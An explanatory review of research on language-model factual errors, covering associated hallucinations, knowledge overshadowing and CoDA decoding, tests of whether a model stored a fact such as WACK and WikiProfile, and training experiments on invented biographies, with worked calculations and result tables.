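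Their test blocks attention from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

*P* is the model's next-token probabilities in normal use, and *Q* is its next-token probabilities with the subject blocked. KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum, over all tokens, of *P* × log(*P*/*M*). With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if *P* and *Q* have no overlap.

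Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 80% normally and 10% when Obama's name is blocked, and gives the rest to one other city. The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.40. If blocking Johnston's name lowers Portland's probability from 12% to 10%, the divergence is below 0.001.

Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for the model's correct answers. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence is above the threshold and as unassociated otherwise. They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They did not ask about birthplaces, so the example of Obama and Chicago is only an illustration.

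Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655 respectively. So only about one error in six or seven was associated. The researchers also sorted the subjects by average monthly views of their Wikipedia pages, as a rough measure of how often each subject appears in training text.

| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
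|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

A model needs to have learned something about a person before it can confuse one fact about them with another. Associated errors, like correct answers, are therefore more common for more popular people.

At layer 25 of Llama, the hidden states for associated errors overlapped almost completely with those for correct answers, and both varied widely from one subject to another. The hidden states for unassociated errors were more alike and formed a separate cluster, probably because they contained less information about the subject.

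This affects methods for detecting errors. Cheang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on different parts of the model's internal activity. They also tested the probability the model gave its answer and the subject's popularity, each on its own. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
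|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Asking Llama the same question five times and checking whether its answers agreed gave a similar result. This check scored 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones, so a model can evidently repeat an associated error quite consistently.

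Jiang and colleagues report a more encouraging result for errors on known facts. Their classifier, which tracked the output's probability from layer to layer, identified these errors with 88% accuracy. But in a sample of the errors, only about half named a wrong entity. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies, such as the one about Isaac Barrow, which are probably easier to distinguish from correct answers.

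Training a model to decline had the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to decline when its answer had been an associated error than when it had been correct. When trained on associated errors instead, Llama declined only 33% of new questions that had produced them.

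### What the blocking test can establish

This study is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues label an error as associated if blocking attention to the subject has a large effect, and then report that associated errors depend on attention to the subject, as correct answers do. They acknowledge that their labelling makes this result "expected". They reply that they also disrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, which they had not used for the labels. Both disruptions strongly affected associated errors and correct answers, and affected unassociated errors less.

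This only partly answers the objection. The blocked attention carries information from the subject's name to the last token, so errors sensitive to the blocking should also be sensitive to damage at the name or the last token. The link with popularity is better evidence, because popularity is measured by Wikipedia page views, which come from outside the model.

The detection results are also only partly circular. Choosing errors that depend strongly on the subject makes them resemble correct answers in that respect, which could explain the low score for attention. But that choice would not stop a classifier from finding a separate signal of truth elsewhere in the hidden states. The best classifier reached only 0.69, so any such signal was weak or hard for a simple classifier to use.

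Some errors in the unassociated group may still depend a good deal on the subject, because an average is a demanding threshold that many correct answers must also fall below. A large effect, in turn, does not prove that the model had learned anything about the person. Children often share a surname with their father, so a model could use the name in the question to guess the father's name without having stored any facts about either.

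An associated error also may not be an error despite knowledge, because a model might associate a politician with a city without having stored the politician's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues did not check whether the models could give the right answer under other conditions.

### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

A model may prefer a wrong association because of knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares its wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often it happens. Yuji Zhang led both studies and is not the Zhang who led *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*.

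Overshadowing can happen when two groups of training sentences share some wording, *X*, but differ in the rest. The more common sentences add *a* and have the answer *A*, while the rarer ones add *b* and have the answer *B*. The error occurs when the model receives *X* with *b* but answers *A*. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea might name Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" influences the answer more than "singer" does.

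The 2025 study measures overshadowing with a relative rate:

*R* = *p*(*A* | *X*, *b*) / *p*(*A* | *X*, *a*)

The numerator is how often the model wrongly gives the common answer, and the denominator is how often it correctly gives that answer. Dividing by the denominator adjusts for models that have not fully learned the common fact. If a model correctly gives *A* 90% of the time and wrongly gives it 45% of the time, *R* is 0.5.

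Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, which let them control three quantities. Popularity, *P*, is the number of common sentences divided by the number of rarer ones. Length, *L*, is the length of *X* and *b* together divided by the length of *b*. In the North Korean example, "singer" is one word out of seven, so *L* is 7. The third is the size of the model, *S*. They found that *R* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity when the other two stayed fixed. For popularity:

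*R* = α log(*P* / *P*₀)

Here α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data, and length and size have equations of the same form. Because the scale is logarithmic, raising the number of common sentences per rare one from 10 to 100 should have the same effect as raising it from 100 to 1,000.

Readers can check this by hand with figures from the 2024 study. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on invented events and their locations. In such data, five events might have the answer "Dubai" and one "Istanbul", and overshadowing would make the model answer "Dubai" for the sixth event too. The rate of these errors, *R*, was 51.2% when the ratio, *P*, was 10 to 1 and 74.4% when it was 100 to 1, a rise of 23.2 points for a tenfold increase. With *P* on a log scale, a straight line through those two results gives *R* = 51.2 + 23.2 × log₁₀(*P*/10), which predicts the rates at the two ratios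 in between.

| Common to rare | Measured rate | Rate on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 25 to 1 | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| 50 to 1 | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| 100 to 1 | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The line fits well over this range, but it cannot hold indefinitely. It gives a rate of 28% when both answers are equally common and passes 100% when one is about 1,300 times as common as the other. Real training text surely contains larger imbalances.

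The 2025 study gives an example from GPT-4o of the effect of length. When the researchers described a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive when the box was opened, the model correctly answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length, still including the word "dead", it answered 50%, which is the answer to the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

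The evidence on size is weaker. In the 2024 tests on random sequences, average rates for the Pythia family ranged only from 77.3% for the smallest model (160 million weights) to 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). On the location task at 10 to 1, GPT-J had a slightly lower rate than a Pythia model less than a tenth of its size.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, found that the effect of model size depends on the stage of training. They followed Pythia models throughout training on similar random sequences. Overshadowing often rose to nearly 100% early on and eventually fell to zero. It started and ended earlier in larger models. The researchers think that training first reduces error on the common sentences, because they account for most of it, and on the rare ones later. As the models recovered, some attention heads began to attend to the words that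 distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

If that is right, overshadowing is partly a sign of unfinished learning. Training on more text, and more varied text, slowed the recovery, which may be why the effect persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. Unfinished learning doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because Zhang and colleagues also trained their models until they stopped improving and still found high rates of overshadowing.

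Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as overgeneralisation, in which the model learns that *X* leads to *A* and ignores the part that should change the answer. They support this with a mathematical upper limit on the error for the common pattern. This limit falls as the number and length of the common sentences increase. The experiments are stronger evidence, because an upper limit does not show what the error will actually be, and the logarithmic law does not follow from it.

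### Reducing the weight of the common answer

The 2025 study also proposes a fix called CoDA, which changes how the model chooses its next token without retraining it. CoDA removes words from the prompt one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each word. If removing a word makes little difference, the model may be ignoring it. CoDA then scores each candidate answer as follows:

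score = log *p*(answer | full prompt) − log *p*(answer | prompt without the ignored word)

In one example, a Qwen model answered a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning with "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian. Suppose Bengio has a probability of 30% with the word "African" and 40% without it, while an African researcher has 5% and 1%. Bengio's score is log(0.75), which is negative, and the other researcher's is log(5), which is positive. CoDA therefore chooses the second name, although the model originally gave it a much lower probability. To avoid very unlikely words, CoDA chooses only among tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

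CoDA raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% on a test that requires altered endings to proverbs, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions about passages with a changed name. The largest gain was on the researchers' own overshadowing data, where Mistral 7B improved from 21.6% to 49.5%. The models still got more than half of the answers wrong on each test.

The proverb and passage tests mainly measure whether a model follows its prompt instead of repeating something it has memorised. The gains were much smaller on ordinary factual questions. Llama 2 7B went from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and from 56.0% to 56.3% on the trivia test TriviaQA. CoDA can help only if the right answer is already among the model's plausible candidates and the prompt contains a word that the model has neglected.

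### The errors to expect about well-known subjects

If strong associations compete in this way, a model's wrong answers about well-known subjects should often be real things connected to the subject. A model might give the city where a politician made a career as the politician's birthplace. In the example from *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, the model gave Afonso II's wife as his mother. When the 2025 overshadowing study asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", a paper by Yi Tay and others, the model named Kaplan, who wrote a more famous paper on scaling laws. Overshadowing could also contribute to confusion between two people who share a name, because the text about them shares wording.

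The prediction applies only to associated errors, not to every error about a famous person. In Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama, unassociated errors still outnumbered associated ones by more than two to one among the most popular subjects. Their questions may partly explain this, since a well-known person can have parents few people have written about. They also did not report how many of the wrong names belonged to someone connected with the subject, which would test the prediction more directly.

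## How to test whether the model had stored the fact

Cheang and colleagues showed that some wrong answers depend on what a model has learned about a person, but they did not check whether the model could also give the right answer. Several tests do check this, and they differ in how well a model must do before a fact counts as stored.

### Six answers and a change of prompt

Simhi and colleagues call their procedure WACK, for "wrong answers despite having correct knowledge". It starts with short-answer questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The prompt includes three solved examples, and the model answers each question six times. One answer is greedy, meaning the model picks the most probable token at every step, and the other five involve some randomness. A program checks each answer for an exact match with the reference answer.

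WACK counts a fact as known if all six answers are right and as unknown if none is. It drops the few questions in between. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report the split for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B in *HACK*, a fuller version of the work. On TriviaQA, each model got all six answers right for about two-thirds of the questions and none right for about 30%. On Natural Questions, the share with all six right was only about a third.

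The next stage puts the known questions into prompts that might cause an error. The "truthful" prompts include a request for accurate answers, and the "persona" prompts are written in the voice of some character. The "Alice-Bob" prompt contains spelling mistakes and describes a student who needs only half marks. The "snowballing" prompts begin with three questions and wrong answers to them, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

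| Prompt | Known facts answered wrongly, TriviaQA | Known facts answered wrongly, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The researchers then tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the fact, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1–3% of the errors they made from ignorance.

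The difference supports the labels, but it is little evidence of the instruction's own effect. WACK selects errors on questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly, so almost any change of wording has a fair chance of restoring the right answer. Other instructions worked just as well. The "truthful" prompts that provoked some of the errors were paraphrases of nearly the same instruction.

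*HACK* also tests for stored knowledge without changing the prompt. Simhi and colleagues calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between right and wrong answers, then added it to 48 attention heads while the model answered. This steering supplies no facts, so it should help only when the model has stored the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of errors despite knowledge and 5–7% of errors from ignorance. The corrections in the ignorance group were either lucky or involved facts that the six answers had missed.

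WACK's weakest point is therefore the first stage. Six failures in one format show only that the model does not readily give the answer in that format. Six successes are better evidence, but a model can guess consistently. Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, then placed it in the Pacific under a truthful prompt. With so few oceans to choose from, the first answer could have been a guess. The plain prompt also had three solved examples while the truthful prompts had only one, which may have caused some of the errors.

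### Errors made with high certainty

Errors despite knowledge might all occur when two answers are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the prompt changes which one the model gives. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by measuring how certain models were when they made such errors. The researchers selected known facts as in WACK and provoked errors with the Alice-Bob prompt and a new one in which a child asks for help with a school project.

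They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy, which reflects how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they needed a threshold that separates certain answers from uncertain ones. They chose the value *t* that minimises this total:

(wrong answers with certainty above *t*) + (right answers with certainty below *t*)

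Suppose four right answers have probabilities of 95%, 80%, 65% and 60%, and four wrong ones have 70%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Any threshold below 40% or above 60% misclassifies at least two answers, but a threshold of 50% misclassifies only the wrong answer at 70%. One of the four wrong answers is therefore a high-certainty error, a rate of 25%.

In the real data, between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the threshold. *HACK* found a similar range, 9–43%, with prompts that resemble ordinary requests. Near-ties therefore cannot explain all of these errors. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 90%.

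Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the high-certainty errors were random noise. They divided the number of these errors that appeared under both prompts by the number that appeared under at least one. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, using token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of the same size. The same questions therefore tend to produce high-certainty errors even when the prompt changes.

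"High certainty" is relative here, because the threshold can be as low as a 50% probability. Some of the overlap could also come from questions with two acceptable answers. If a model gave the reference answer to one prompt and the other acceptable answer to the next, the exact-match rule would always count the second as a high-certainty error. This is probably uncommon, since the researchers inspected 40 answers marked wrong for *HACK* and found only one that was essentially right.

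Like Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations, these errors show no outward sign of uncertainty, but here the model had already given the right answer six times.

### Testing a fact in ten ways

WACK uses one form of one question to establish whether a model knows a fact, whereas Calderon and colleagues test each fact in ten forms. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They used it on 13 models and collected eight answers to every question with reasoning and eight without. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

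Two of the ten tasks test encoding. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage with a question at the end. Four tasks test knowledge without the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist in different words, and two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

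The score for a question is the fraction of answers that are correct, leaving out vague replies. The model passes if it scores above one half. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without reasoning. It counts as known only if the model passes all four knowledge questions. Combining these results gives five profiles.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
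|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall: encoded, known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with reasoning: encoded, known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure: encoded, not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| Inference: not encoded, known with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

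GPT-5.2 is a later model than GPT-5 but encoded 92% of the facts, below the 95–98% estimated for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The second and third rows add up to the share of facts that the models encoded but could not recall without reasoning, which was 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. Reasoning recovered 58% of those facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65%.

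Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for why reasoning helps with questions such as who played bass in a band, where there is nothing to work out. Reasoning might produce more varied answers, some of which happen to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model recall an answer it has stored. They favour the last explanation because reasoning made these models right more consistently, which greater variety would not do, and recovered less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. But the smaller Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning, became less consistent when told to think step by step.

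*Thinking to Recall* (2026) supports this account and offers two mechanisms. Producing extra tokens gives a model more computation before it answers, and recalling related facts can lead it to the right one. But accuracy falls when the model invents facts while reasoning.

### One success or four

WikiProfile deliberately sets a lower bar for encoding than for knowledge. It counts a fact as encoded if the model passes any one test of encoding, but as not known if the model fails any one test of knowledge. Each rule is reasonable on its own, because a model that can complete the passage must have got the answer from somewhere, and a person who could name a band's bassist only when the question had a certain form would not seem to know the answer very well. But using both rules together exaggerates the gap between encoding and knowledge.

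To see how much, suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any task on any fact, and that the results are independent:

encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ = 66%

These figures are fairly close to GPT-5's actual 95% and 62%, even though this imaginary model is equally good at both kinds of task. Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next. The rules therefore probably account for only part of the gap.

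The rules also affect the comparison between popular and obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues conclude that obscurity affects recall much more than encoding. But if the imaginary model's chance of passing a task rose from 90% to 96%, its encoding rate would rise by less than one percentage point and its knowledge rate by 19 points.

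Comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides are more reliable. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. The models could often recognise an answer they could not produce, which is good evidence of a recall problem. The gains from reasoning are also more reliable, because the researchers applied the same four-question rule with and without it.

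GPT-5 failed the full test for about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but for only 17% if just the direct questions count, so the size of the problem depends on which questions a user cares about. Testing on facts from Wikipedia also favours the model, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training.

### Rewording the question

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked whether any equivalent prompt would correct a model's wrong answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. They varied the wording, the instruction and the amount of randomness in the answers, and checked that the new wordings contained no hints.

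They sort errors into three groups. If at least one prompt produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people who know the story of Noah still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If no prompt produces the right answer, the error is a confabulation, unless the model expresses uncertainty at least once. They classify those cases as expressed uncertainty and do not count them as hallucinations.

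Labels based on about ten paraphrases were fairly stable and agreed well with those from the full set of 30. Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The correction rates below are for the methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty.

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, model not invited to say "I don't know" | 62% | 36% | 2% |
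| Share of errors, model invited to say it | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Errors corrected | about 30% | 2–4% | under 1% |
| Most useful sign of uncertainty | Disagreement between repeated answers | Hidden states | The wording of the answer |

Of the 14 methods, only those that bring in outside information corrected confabulations at a meaningful rate, about 20%. These methods still corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations, perhaps because the information they added did not always include the missing fact. Detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest scores to answers that already expressed uncertainty, which are the least likely to mislead anyone. When the models could answer "I don't know", these detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained.

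In the table, confabulations fall from 36% to 4% when the prompt includes one extra instruction, which tells the models to say so if they are uncertain. Most of these errors move into another group. The wrong answers were therefore mostly not firmly held, and the models gave them because nothing in the prompt suggested that they could decline.

The test also gives a model 150 chances to guess the right answer, because it combines ten paraphrases, three instructions and five settings for randomness. If each combination had an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. The real chance is lower because a model's answers to similar prompts are similar, but some semantic illusions are surely lucky guesses. Luck is unlikely to explain most of them, because for a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on about one wording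 in six and Llama on about one in eight.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the wording that would have worked may not be among those tried. Trying more wordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. As Kim and colleagues point out, their confabulation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the model cannot access the knowledge.

Kim and colleagues' definition of "confabulation" is one of several. In medicine, the word describes false accounts that patients give, without meaning to deceive, to fill gaps in memory. Some researchers would like it to replace "hallucination", and Kazei uses it for invented answers. In work on semantic entropy, it means wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A model that gives the same wrong date however the question is worded is confabulating by Kim and colleagues' definition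 but not by the semantic entropy definition. Figures for "confabulation" from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

### The Greenland question under each test

Llama 3.1 8B gave "polar bear" as Greenland's national animal, but switched to "Arctic fox" after being instructed to be accurate. This example shows how the rules differ.

| Test | What it compares | How it would classify the case |
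|---|---|---|
| WACK | Six answers to the plain question and one to the altered prompt | An error despite knowledge, because all six plain answers were right |
| High-certainty test | The certainty of "Arctic fox" and the threshold | An error despite knowledge, with high certainty if it exceeds the threshold |
| WikiProfile | Completion of a Wikipedia passage and four plain questions | Probably encoded, but known only if the model can also name Greenland when asked about the polar bear |
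| Re-elicitation test | The first prompt and equivalent ones | A semantic illusion if the altered prompt comes first, or no error if the plain one does |

WACK and the re-elicitation test can both indicate that the model was able to give the right answer. WACK starts with a right answer and looks for a prompt that makes the model get it wrong, and the re-elicitation test does the reverse. WikiProfile might not detect the error, because it classifies facts and never uses the instruction that produced "Arctic fox".

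### What counts as stored

The tests can contradict each other on harder questions. Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The full name "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. WACK would almost certainly classify this as ignorance.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, reach the opposite conclusion, because they define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Their score is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that a model puts in the right order:

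*K* = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

Pairing each of the two right answers to the Volvo question, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's own probabilities rank the right answer higher in three of them, so *K* is 0.375. A simple classifier, trained on the model's hidden states to judge whether an answer was correct, ranked the right answer higher in all eight, for a *K* of 1.

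They repeated this with about 1,700 questions and three models. On average, the classifier's scores were 40% higher than the best scores from the models' visible probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If this is correct, a model may have stored a fact that it won't produce however often it is asked, and some errors that look like ignorance are failures of recall.

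A classifier may learn what plausible answers look like instead of reading a stored fact. It could favor "Volvo Buses", for example, because that answer shares a word with the question. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing facts that are hard to guess and by training the classifier on other questions, but they could not remove it. They also used the same wording for all 1,000 attempts at each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different prompt might bring out such hidden facts.

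The disagreement is partly about what "know" means. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asks whether a model must answer every paraphrase of a question correctly to know a fact, and whether it can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. Its survey found that philosophers and computer scientists prefer different definitions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that researchers lack clear conditions for saying that a model knows something. It proposes the philosophical idea of tacit knowledge, which concerns the internal structure that causes and explains the model's answers.

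The right definition depends on the purpose of the test, and experiments cannot settle it. A developer deciding how to repair an error needs to know whether any reasonable prompt gets the right answer, since that would make new training data unnecessary. One correct answer is enough to show this if it is hard to guess. Someone deciding whether to trust a model needs the stricter definition, because users typically ask a question once and in their own words.

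All of these tests compare answers with a known right one, so they do not apply directly to fabricated entities. The closest equivalent is to test whether a different wording makes the model reject the premise, as Jung and Gonen did with GPT-OSS 20B. A rejection would show that the model can avoid the error, but not that it had stored a fact, since it may only have failed to recognise the name.

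## Experiments that train models on invented people

Researchers use tests such as WACK and WikiProfile to infer what a finished model has stored from its answers. In other experiments, they control the training data. They write biographies of people who do not exist, train a model on some of them and hold back the rest, so they know which of these facts the model was trained on. This is very hard to establish for a commercial model trained on trillions of words. The researchers draw the facts at random, so the model cannot work them out from anything else, and they can calculate the chance of a lucky guess.

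### One person held out

Suppose an experimenter invents *N* people and gives each a degree subject chosen at random from a list of 100. The experimenter trains a model on biographies of everyone except Clara, who appears nowhere in the training text, and then asks the model for each person's subject, including Clara's.

| Person | Model's answer | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| In the training text | Right | The model has very probably stored the fact, since a guess would succeed once in 100 times |
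| In the training text | Wrong, but right with another wording | An error despite knowledge |
| In the training text | Wrong with every wording | Probably an error from ignorance, although the model may have stored the fact in a form that questions do not reach |
| Clara | Wrong | An error from ignorance, because the model had nothing to store |
| Clara | Right | A lucky guess, or a leak in the training text |

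Clara's biography is in the experimenter's files, but the model would respond the same way if nobody had written it. The experiment therefore distinguishes people the model has read about from people it has not, but cannot distinguish an obscure real person from an invented one.

The experimenter can also check whether the model is too confident about Clara. The usual measure is the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that knows nothing about Clara should spread its probability evenly over the 100 subjects, for a loss of ln 100, or 4.61. Suppose it instead gives 50% to one subject and divides the rest among the other 99. Its favourite is right once in 100 times, so its average loss over many people like Clara is:

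0.01 × ln 2 + 0.99 × ln 198 ≈ 5.24

An average loss above 4.61 on unseen people means the model favours particular answers without any basis. A loss below 4.61 on people in the training text means the model has learned something about them.

Leaks of held-out data into training are hard to rule out. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, notes that details from a held-out biography could still appear in the false statements the model learned to reject.

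### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Most of these experiments build on a dataset from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton and studied communications at MIT. In one version of the dataset, each biography has six sentences, each based on one of about 50 templates. In the other, a Llama model wrote the biographies in a more natural style.

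Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) on questions about half of the people. Finally, they tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half.

When each person had only one biography, the models could recite the text, but their accuracy on questions was sometimes close to zero. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies with different wording or sentence order. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the hidden states and found that models trained on varied text stored a person's attributes almost entirely at the name. Models trained on a single text per person spread the attributes over the surrounding words, so a question that contained only the name could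 not retrieve them.

Training on several varied biographies of some people, whom the researchers call celebrities, also improved the models' answers about people who had only one. The models seem to have learned a way of storing facts that carried over from one person to another. Including questions in the training from the start worked even with one biography per person, and accuracy was 86.6% on the template biographies and 77.7% on the Llama ones.

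These errors are hard to classify. A model that can finish Forger's biography but cannot answer any question about Forger has the fact in its weights. Under WikiProfile, the fact would count as encoded but not known, while under the re-elicitation test, which uses only questions, the wrong answer would count as a confabulation.

### Confident answers about strangers

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on people held out of training. The researchers trained a model with 44 million weights on 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes much like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. The model never saw the same biography twice, because a program shuffled the sentences and chose new templates each time. For each person, the researchers reserved five templates per attribute for testing, so reciting training sentences would not help the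 model on the test.

Learning had three phases. In a very short first phase, the model learned which universities, cities and companies exist, and reached the loss of a model that knows nothing about individuals (the equivalent of 4.61 in Clara's case). The loss then stayed at that level for a long time, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau.

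During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the place where it produces the answer. To test whether this caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues restarted the training with attention patterns supplied from a copy that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

The loss on 16,000 people the model had never seen rose above the no-knowledge level shortly after the plateau. So the model began to give confident wrong answers about these people at about the same time as it began to give right answers about the people in its training text.

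A likely reason is that a circuit that turns names into attributes will do so for any name. A stranger's name was also made of familiar parts, since the 64,000 people's names were drawn from 900 first names and 1,000 surnames. Each first name belonged to about 71 people and each surname to 64.

On average, the model was less confident about people it had not seen than about those it had, which should make some of these errors detectable, but it is less clear how well that works. Suslov trained a classifier to tell from a model's hidden state at the end of a question whether the model had seen all, some or none of the requested facts. On questions that asked for a fact, the classifier was right about half the time for both seen and unseen people, compared with a third for guessing. Suslov's model was also small, with 600 million weights.

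### New facts that damage old ones

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that contain facts that are new to it, and some researchers suspected that this teaches models to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using real facts from Wikidata and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave it in 170 answers to ten versions of a prompt, then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data.

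The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A straight-line equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of all the fine-tuning examples. If half the examples are known and the model has learned only those, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6%, which falls to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown half too. The damage was much greater after 50 passes through data made up entirely of unknown facts. The model then correctly answered only 55.8% of questions about facts it had previously known well, compared with 98.4% after training on well-known facts.

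Using invented people makes this experiment cleaner. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped that performance recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

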